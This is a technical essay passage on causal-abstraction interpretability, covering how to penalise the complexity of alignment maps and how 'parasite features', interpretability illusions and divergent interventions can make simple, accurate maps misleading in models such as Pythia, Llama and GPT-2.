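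*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) objects that surplus description length needs effectively unlimited data and a value for the best possible loss, which is often unknown. It replaces that value with the trained model's test loss. Neither objection is serious here, because researchers can generate as many interventions as they like, and Whitney and colleagues let them choose a tolerance in place of the best possible loss. The substitution also makes a map that learns nothing look very simple, because its loss during training is about the same as its final loss, so the excess is close to zero. We would have to report the map's accuracy as well, which returns us to a trade-off between two numbers.

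### Giving the map as much power as the network

A scrambled layer is like the intercepted message in code: it contains the information, but not in a form that every reader can use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a set V of permitted predictors. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average number of bits that any predictor in V needs to encode Y when it has X, and H_V(Y) the lowest number when it does not. The usable information is

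I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, the two can be very different. Suppose X holds a random bit K and the value of Y xor K, where Y is also a random bit. The mutual information is 1 bit, because the xor of the two bits in X is Y. A linear probe can do no better than guess, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If we give the probe the xor of the two bits instead, the usable information rises to 1 bit.

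Processing can therefore create usable information, although it can never increase mutual information. In the scrambled network, S makes R unusable to a linear reader and S⁻¹ makes it usable again, so R can be linearly available in one place and not in the other without contradiction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations in general, that how much a reader can use depends on the reader's expressiveness and biases as well as on the representation.

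The definition does not specify which V to use. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the assumption is stated openly. For alignment maps, choosing V amounts to choosing a map family, so usable information gives one point on the accuracy-complexity curve.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, propose taking V from the network by giving the probe exactly the same form as the component that reads the representation. The probe then measures how much information that component could extract. If the component computes a weighted sum, the probe should be linear. If the component is an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words, the probe should be an attention head with newly trained weights.

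They tested this on sentence structure, meaning which word depends on which. An English sentence carried about 31.2 bits of this information on average. A probe built like an attention head extracted 28.0 bits from the best layer of BERT, compared with 27.7 for ALBERT and 25.5 for RoBERTa, two related models. A more restricted probe, which used one matrix for two roles that an attention head keeps separate, extracted only 23 bits from the best English model. A limit that looked reasonable but did not match the network therefore missed about 5 bits. The probes extracted much less from an untrained model, so the principle also passes the comparison with random weights, at least on this task.

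The principle handles the scrambler because, once we insert S⁻¹, the component that reads the layer includes S⁻¹, so an alignment map can contain something equally powerful without penalty. In a network where only a weighted sum follows the layer, the same rule would allow only linear maps. This is arguably the least arbitrary measure considered here, because its limit comes from the network we are studying.

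The principle still leaves some choices open. The next component could be a single neuron, a layer, or the entire rest of the network, and each gives a different limit. An alignment map must also write its result back into the layer, but the principle covers only reading. We could limit writing by the power of the component before the layer, but nobody seems to have proposed or tested this.

A bigger worry is that the principle allows a powerful map whenever the network is powerful. If S⁻¹ is a ten-layer RevNet, the principle permits every ten-layer RevNet, including ones that do something quite different from S⁻¹. Maps of that size could fit both And-Or and And-Or-And perfectly to networks that Sutter and colleagues had trained to follow only one of them. Pimentel and colleagues state that probing has a corresponding limit, because it shows what a component could use and not what it does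 use. When they replaced the trained probe with BERT's own attention weights, no single head came close to reproducing the sentence structure, although several heads might do so together.

A stricter rule would count everything in the map except weights copied from the network. S⁻¹ would then have zero complexity, while a different RevNet of the same size would be counted in full. This is a form of conditional program length and has the same loophole, since a short program could use the network's weights to rebuild the proof's map by search. Someone would again have to set a limit on running time.

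### Limits on size instead of number

We can also limit the size of a map's weights, regardless of how many it has. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information for linear predictors of a continuous quantity. If the weights have a total norm of at most 1, the bound depends on the lengths of the vectors and the number of examples, but not on the vectors' dimension. With inputs and outputs of length at most 1, the bound is about 0.45 bits for 10,000 examples and 0.045 bits for a million, with 90% confidence. It is the same for 16 activations as for 4,096, so limiting the norm can make layers of different widths easier to compare.

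A norm would not help much if we applied it to W, because every rotation of the same layer has the same norm, including the identity. It is more informative for the swap. For a one-dimensional block, the norm of u vᵀ is the length of u times the length of v, and since vᵀu = 1 this equals

1 / cos θ

where θ is the angle between the direction the map reads and the direction it writes. A rotation always scores 1. The neurons that held L + R and R needed an angle of 45 degrees, which gives 1.41, and an angle of 89 degrees gives 57. At that angle, the map turns a tiny difference between two hidden states into a large change, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. Parameter counts can't detect this, because every invertible linear map gets the same 2,046.

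The same idea could restrict non-linear maps. For the identity-of-first-argument algorithm, the map must send states in the first hidden layer that are sometimes only 0.0006 apart to states that lead to different answers. States in that layer that lead to different answers are at least about 0.024 apart, so the map would have to stretch some differences by a factor of roughly 40. A limit on stretching would exclude such a map however many parameters it had, and would target the kind of overfitting that the theorem's proof relies on.

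But a norm assumes that distances between activations are meaningful. As with the trained one-hot vectors, we can rescale a layer and compensate in the next layer's weights, and a limit on absolute size will then affect the same map differently. Measuring stretch within one layer avoids that problem, but the scrambler can still bring distant states together, so that even the correct map has to pull them apart.

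### Rankings on which several measures agree

If no measure is clearly right, we could accept a ranking only when several measures support it. On the Pythia model, we would then rank the one-layer RevNet as simpler than the rotation, because all three counts agree. With a one-dimensional block, the counts disagree, so we would leave the two maps unranked. Dominance already keeps a comparison from changing when the complexity axis is stretched, and requiring agreement would also protect it from measures that order the maps differently.

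If a map had to have a shorter code under every prior to count as simpler, no map ever would, because for any two maps, some prior favours the first and another favours the second. Researchers must therefore decide which measures to include. Counting stored numbers is nearly the same as counting free parameters, so agreement between those two measures adds little. A mix of swap parameters, shuffled-answer capacity and stretching would be more informative, because a map can do well on one and badly on another. All three would still penalise a scrambled layer, so I would also include a measure that gives the map credit for components it copies from the network.

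## Whether a simple and accurate map can still be wrong

Even with an agreed measure of a map's complexity, a complexity penalty relies on the assumption that a simple, accurate map has probably found a variable the network uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) give counterexamples in *Parasite Features*. Their maps are linear and swap a single dimension, and the swaps have the predicted effect on new inputs, but the network has no reason to use the variables these maps identify.

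### Joining two unrelated directions

Language models normally choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. An absurd algorithm could instead choose by gender, with a singular verb for a masculine subject and a plural verb for a feminine one. It would continue "The woman next to the counter" with "are", which no competent model would do.

Sutter and colleagues describe a model that nevertheless seems to follow this algorithm. They copy an ordinary language model and add one neuron, which is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The rest of the model doesn't use this neuron, so the copy behaves exactly like the original. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the verb is singular or plural. An alignment map can place its latent variable on a line at 45 degrees to both directions. A swap along that line takes the difference in gender from the unused neuron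 and adds part of it to the direction that controls the verb. If we swap the variable's value from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, the verb becomes plural.

The example combines two kinds of direction. A discriminative direction separates the inputs. States with a feature lie above a threshold δ_disc along it, and states without the feature lie below −δ_disc. A steering direction controls the output, which is of one kind when the state lies above δ_steer along it and of another when the state lies below −δ_steer. If a map links two such directions but the network does not, the feature it identifies is a parasite feature.

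This can happen in real networks even without an unused neuron. A model that chooses between "he" and "she" has to represent gender somewhere, and a map can use that representation for a different purpose. The definition is partly informal because it is hard to say exactly when a network treats two directions independently. Sutter and colleagues suggest it is generally enough that the two features are unrelated in the training data, or that moving along one direction leaves the other's decision boundary unchanged.

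### When a linear map can join them

Their main theorem gives three conditions under which some invertible linear map makes the algorithm fit. There must be a steering direction, there must be a discriminative direction that is not parallel to it, and the hidden states must satisfy

gap / spread > (max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc)

The gap is the distance from the steering threshold to the nearest hidden state, and max is the largest absolute value of any state along the steering direction. The spread is the greatest distance between two states of the same class along the discriminative direction.

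The proof uses the fact that a one-dimensional linear swap reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. It sets v to the discriminative direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, it sets

u = discriminative direction + λ × steering direction

The number λ must be large enough that a swap between classes crosses the steering threshold, but small enough that a swap within a class does not. The third condition guarantees that such a λ exists.

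Suppose one neuron encodes gender, with values from 1.9 to 2.1 for women and from −2.1 to −1.9 for men. A second neuron makes the verb plural when its value is above 1 and singular when it is below −1. All the subjects are singular, so its values lie between −2 and −1.5. With δ_disc = 1.8, the left side of the condition is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and the right side is 3/3.6 = 0.83, so the condition holds. With λ = 1, the map reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 1). A swap from a woman's sentence into a man's adds at least 3.8 to both neurons, so the second neuron rises to at least 1.8 and the verb becomes plural. A swap between two women's sentences changes the second neuron by at most 0.2, so the verb stays singular.

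That last case shows that the theorem is missing a condition. The algorithm predicts "are" whenever the gender is feminine, but the network still outputs "is". For the two to agree exactly on every swap, the network's ordinary answers must also match the algorithm's, as the theorem about unrestricted maps explicitly assumed. The gender task does not meet this condition, so the theorem cannot guarantee a perfect score there.

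The map in this example has the same form as the correct map for the two neurons that held L + R and R, but with the neurons in the opposite order. Any measure that depends only on the map and ignores the order of the neurons must give both maps the same complexity, even though only the correct map's variable is real.

Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation can't amplify a difference, so the classes must be further apart, with δ_disc greater than max + δ_steer. In the example, the gender values would have to be more than 3 away from zero. The proof uses the difference between the two directions for both reading and writing. Under the paper's definitions, this pushes the output the wrong way, but the sum of the two directions works with the same bounds.

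### Gender agreement in Pythia-1b

The experiments compared one-dimensional rotations with a new family, rotation-plus-linear maps. A rotation-plus-linear map first rotates the whole hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to only the first two coordinates. The swap replaces one of those two coordinates.

For the gender task, Sutter and colleagues trained both kinds of map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. They intervened on Pythia-1b at the last token of the subject and used the log-odds score from *CausalGym*. Rotation-plus-linear maps had strong effects across layers, with the best result at layer 4. Rotations alone had some effect but could not consistently align gender with the verb.

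The task was repeated on two other models. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best layer scored 2.83 with rotation-plus-linear maps and 2.03 with rotations alone. In GPT2-medium, rotations alone did just as well, with a best score of 2.53 compared with 2.46 for rotation-plus-linear maps. A score of 2.5 means that the swap multiplies the odds of the plural verb over the singular one by about 12. The model may still prefer the same verb after the swap, so these scores don't show how high IIA would be. But they do show that restricting maps to rotations doesn't reliably protect against a wrong map.

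The GPT2-medium scores also suggest poor training. At layer 14, rotations scored 2.31 and rotation-plus-linear maps scored 1.08, although every rotation is also a rotation-plus-linear map. Either training failed to find the better map, or it found one that did not generalize to the test sentences.

### The carry in Llama-3.1-8B

Unlike the gender algorithm, carrying is a serious hypothesis about how a language model adds. A 2025 benchmark by Aaron Mueller and co-authors included the carry as a variable that a model might use. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, but Mueller and his co-authors could not find the carry with the benchmark's rotations.

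If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, swapping in the source's carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000. Rotation-plus-linear maps succeeded where rotations had failed, and did best at layer 20.

This score is weak evidence that the model uses a carry, though a researcher could easily have reported it as the discovery of a carry variable that rotations had missed. Sutter and colleagues kept the same setup and trained maps to make the carry change the answer by amounts from 1 to 9 instead of 10. No sensible method of addition does this, yet every version reached an accuracy of at least 96.6%. The original search would therefore probably have succeeded whether or not the model uses a carry.

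They also moved randomly chosen prompts to points throughout the plane formed by the two coordinates that the linear part of each map mixes, and recorded how the output changed. In both tasks, the two classes of prompt were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary number agreement. There, each class already lay in the region that produces its own verb form, and the two directions were no longer perpendicular.

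I would give less weight to the right angle than they do, because rescaling the unswapped coordinate changes the angle on the plot without changing any swap. The natural difference between the classes runs along a line where the output stays the same, and this is more informative because rescaling cannot change it.

They also removed the plane from the hidden state at layer 20. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes gave an average of 99.12% (±0.13) over ten trials. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for missing components, so the small drop doesn't rule out that Llama normally uses the plane. They don't claim that Llama has no carry variable, since it could encode one non-linearly.

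### How much a rotation-plus-linear map can do

Sutter and colleagues describe rotation-plus-linear maps as "only marginally more expressive" than rotations. This is true of the parameter count, since a 2 × 2 matrix adds four numbers to the more than eight million in a rotation of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. But for a one-dimensional variable, these maps can make every swap that any invertible linear map can make. (The following derivation is original, not a published result.)

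Any such swap is determined by the vectors u and v, with vᵀu = 1. Two vectors always lie in a common plane, however many dimensions the layer has. Choose a rotation whose first two coordinates span that plane, and write u = (u₁, u₂) and v = (v₁, v₂) in those coordinates. Then apply the matrix

L = [ v₁  v₂ ; −u₂  u₁ ]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Its determinant is v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ = 1, so it is invertible. Its first row is v, so the swapped coordinate reads along v. Multiplying L by u gives (1, 0), so the first column of L⁻¹ is u, and the map writes the result back along u. The swap is therefore exactly the one we started with.

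In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used only symmetric matrices with positive eigenvalues for the linear part. This restriction does not reduce what the maps can do, because if we turn the first coordinate axis until it lies between u and v, such a matrix gives the same swap.

The experiments compared rotations with the full family of invertible linear maps. In Llama, moving from rotations to invertible maps doubles the number of free parameters that affect the swap, from 4,095 to 8,190. More importantly, the map no longer has to read and write along the same direction, which makes it much easier to join a discriminative direction to an unrelated steering direction. The results therefore apply directly to other work that uses invertible linear maps, but they do not show that a tiny increase in expressiveness is enough to produce parasites.

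### The dispute over interpretability illusions

The problem was already familiar from an argument about rotations. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned that a swap along one direction can create a variable instead of finding one. They called this an interpretability illusion and gave a small network as an example. It copies a number x through three hidden neurons:

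h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The third neuron carries x to the output. The first also varies with x but is causally disconnected, which means it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, which means it could affect the output but is always zero. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping the third neuron gives an output of 5. Swapping along the direction halfway between the first two neurons changes h from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and also gives an output of 5.

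Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, where the variable is the order of the names. They used DAS to find one direction in the feed-forward block of layer 8 and another in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The block maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the activation dimensions are disconnected. For the residual stream, they counted a direction as disconnected if three attention heads known to copy the name could not read it.

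The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, measured in log-odds. A reduction above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the swap replaces | Reduction in preference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
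| All activations in the block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

They conclude that the first direction is an illusion, because its effect depends mainly on a part that cannot influence the model by itself. The second direction passes the same test. When they replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger.

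Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the test would also reject correct explanations. They remove the disconnected part of the third neuron's direction in the small network, which leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. They argue that useful directions often overlap with disconnected ones, and that this is not a flaw.

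Their calculation depends on not rescaling the vector to length one. They say in a footnote that rescaling, which Makelov and colleagues do in their code, would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. With rescaling, the swap gives h = (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. The supposedly illusory direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output and both shortened vectors lie along it. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the correct direction does. The test therefore can't identify the illusion in this network with or without rescaling.

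This supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that the network copies its input in two equally valid ways. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network, where a rotation of the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions. But they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

The two sides also interpret the IIA of 4.2% differently. Wu and colleagues see a failed alignment, since GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the examples. They reproduced the low score in the feed-forward block but reached about 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a behaviour, so a component matters if intervening on it nearly halves the model's preference for the right name, even when the answer stays the same. On average, GPT-2 starts by favouring the right name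 by about 33 to 1, and a reduction of 46.7% would leave it at about 6.5 to 1. That effect is real, but anyone judging by IIA would have rejected the alignment.

In a second experiment, on factual recall in GPT2-XL, the swaps often did change the answer, for example from Paris to Rome. But Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues rightly object that this shows only that some direction can make the model return the source's answer. The dispute therefore left little evidence of illusions that score well on new examples in real models. The carry experiment provides some, though unlike in those illusions, a parasite's discriminative direction need not be disconnected and its steering direction need not be dormant.

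### Hidden states that no input produces

A swap can also mislead by putting the network into an unnatural state. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r. If we take the first coordinate from one state at the edge and the second from another, the result can be r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that repeating such swaps will eventually produce states outside almost any natural range. It also measures this departure from natural states in three common methods, including Boundless DAS.

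Some divergence is harmless, for example when the change lies in directions that later layers ignore. Divergence is a problem when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. The paper constructs a small network and adds the average difference between classes A and B to a state from B. The network then outputs A, as intended, but in one case entirely through a neuron that is inactive for every natural input. In some contexts, the same change makes the network output a third class, C, which no natural state would produce there. A test confined to other contexts would miss this.

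This intervention has no trained parameters, so a complexity penalty would be close to zero. Training can instead penalize the distance between each swapped state and the average natural state with the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty of this kind reduced divergence without lowering IIA. On synthetic data, maps that caused less divergence also tended to work better on a new set of classes. Staying closer to natural states makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

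Parasites can also pass this check. When a swap makes the verb after "man" plural, the new state may resemble one that the model normally reaches after a plural subject.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even when each map works as claimed, there may be no single right answer. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Maxime Méloux and co-authors that causal abstraction is non-identifiable, meaning the same network can fit several algorithms or maps. A complexity penalty helps if the alternatives differ in complexity. But in the network that copies x, each direction comes from a rotation, involves swapping one dimension and scores 100%, so both receive the same penalty.

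Parasites make non-identifiability worse because they add alignments that a good method would reject. But the two problems are separate, because even if exactly one map in the permitted family fits an algorithm, that map could still be a parasite.

### What a complexity penalty would catch

A penalty works best against the problem it was designed for, a large map that memorises or computes the answers itself. It works less well against the other failures.

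| Failure | Effect of a complexity penalty | More direct check |
|---|---|---|
| A flexible map supplies the algorithm | Large, if the penalty is high enough | Untrained networks and new kinds of input |
| A general linear map finds a parasite | Small, and the same as for a correct map of that form | Absurd versions of the algorithm |
| A rotation finds a parasite or an illusion | None compared with other rotations | Swapping the whole plane or component |
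| A swap activates a hidden pathway | None if the map is simple | Comparison with natural states, in many contexts |
| Several maps fit | Decides only if their complexity differs | Interventions on which they disagree |

The carry shows how uncertain the second row is. Allowing only rotations would have rejected the carry map, but also the correct map for neurons that hold L + R and R. With a penalty in bits, the result again depends on the number of pairs. At 8 bits per number, the extra 4,095 parameters add 32,760 bits. Suppose rotations do no better than chance at predicting whether the tens digit changes, and the larger map is right 97% of the time. The larger map then saves about 0.81 bits per pair, so it takes about 41,000 pairs to offset the penalty. The training set had 34,400 pairs, but there are over 65 million possible pairs in two-digit addition.

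Testing on new inputs does not solve the problem either. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on Llama so that a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, controlled whether the model judged the sentence positive or negative. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives absent from training, and the swap still raised the odds of the intended judgement over the other about 37-fold. Makelov and colleagues likewise tested their name-order directions with new names, objects, places and sentence templates. A parasite generalises because both of its directions do. The model recognises new food words as food, and the steering direction works on new sentences.

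A better test is to try to fit maps to deliberately wrong versions of the algorithm. If a map can make the carry add 7 as easily as 10, success with 10 is little evidence that the network represents the carry. This extends Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which use random labels, to algorithms in which a variable has the wrong effect. Researchers can run the test without knowing how the network works. It shows whether the score is informative, but cannot show that the variable is absent.

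We can also test for a parasite in a plane by swapping both coordinates instead of one. In the gender example, copying both neurons from a woman's sentence gives the man's sentence a natural value on the neuron that controls the verb, and because that value is singular, the effect disappears. The effect of a real variable should survive this swap if the base and source differ only in that variable, because the natural difference between them then includes whatever the network uses. Sutter and colleagues removed the plane but do not report swapping it, although the test would need no further training. The comparison with the whole feed-forward block in GPT-2 follows the same logic, and the apparent effect vanished there.
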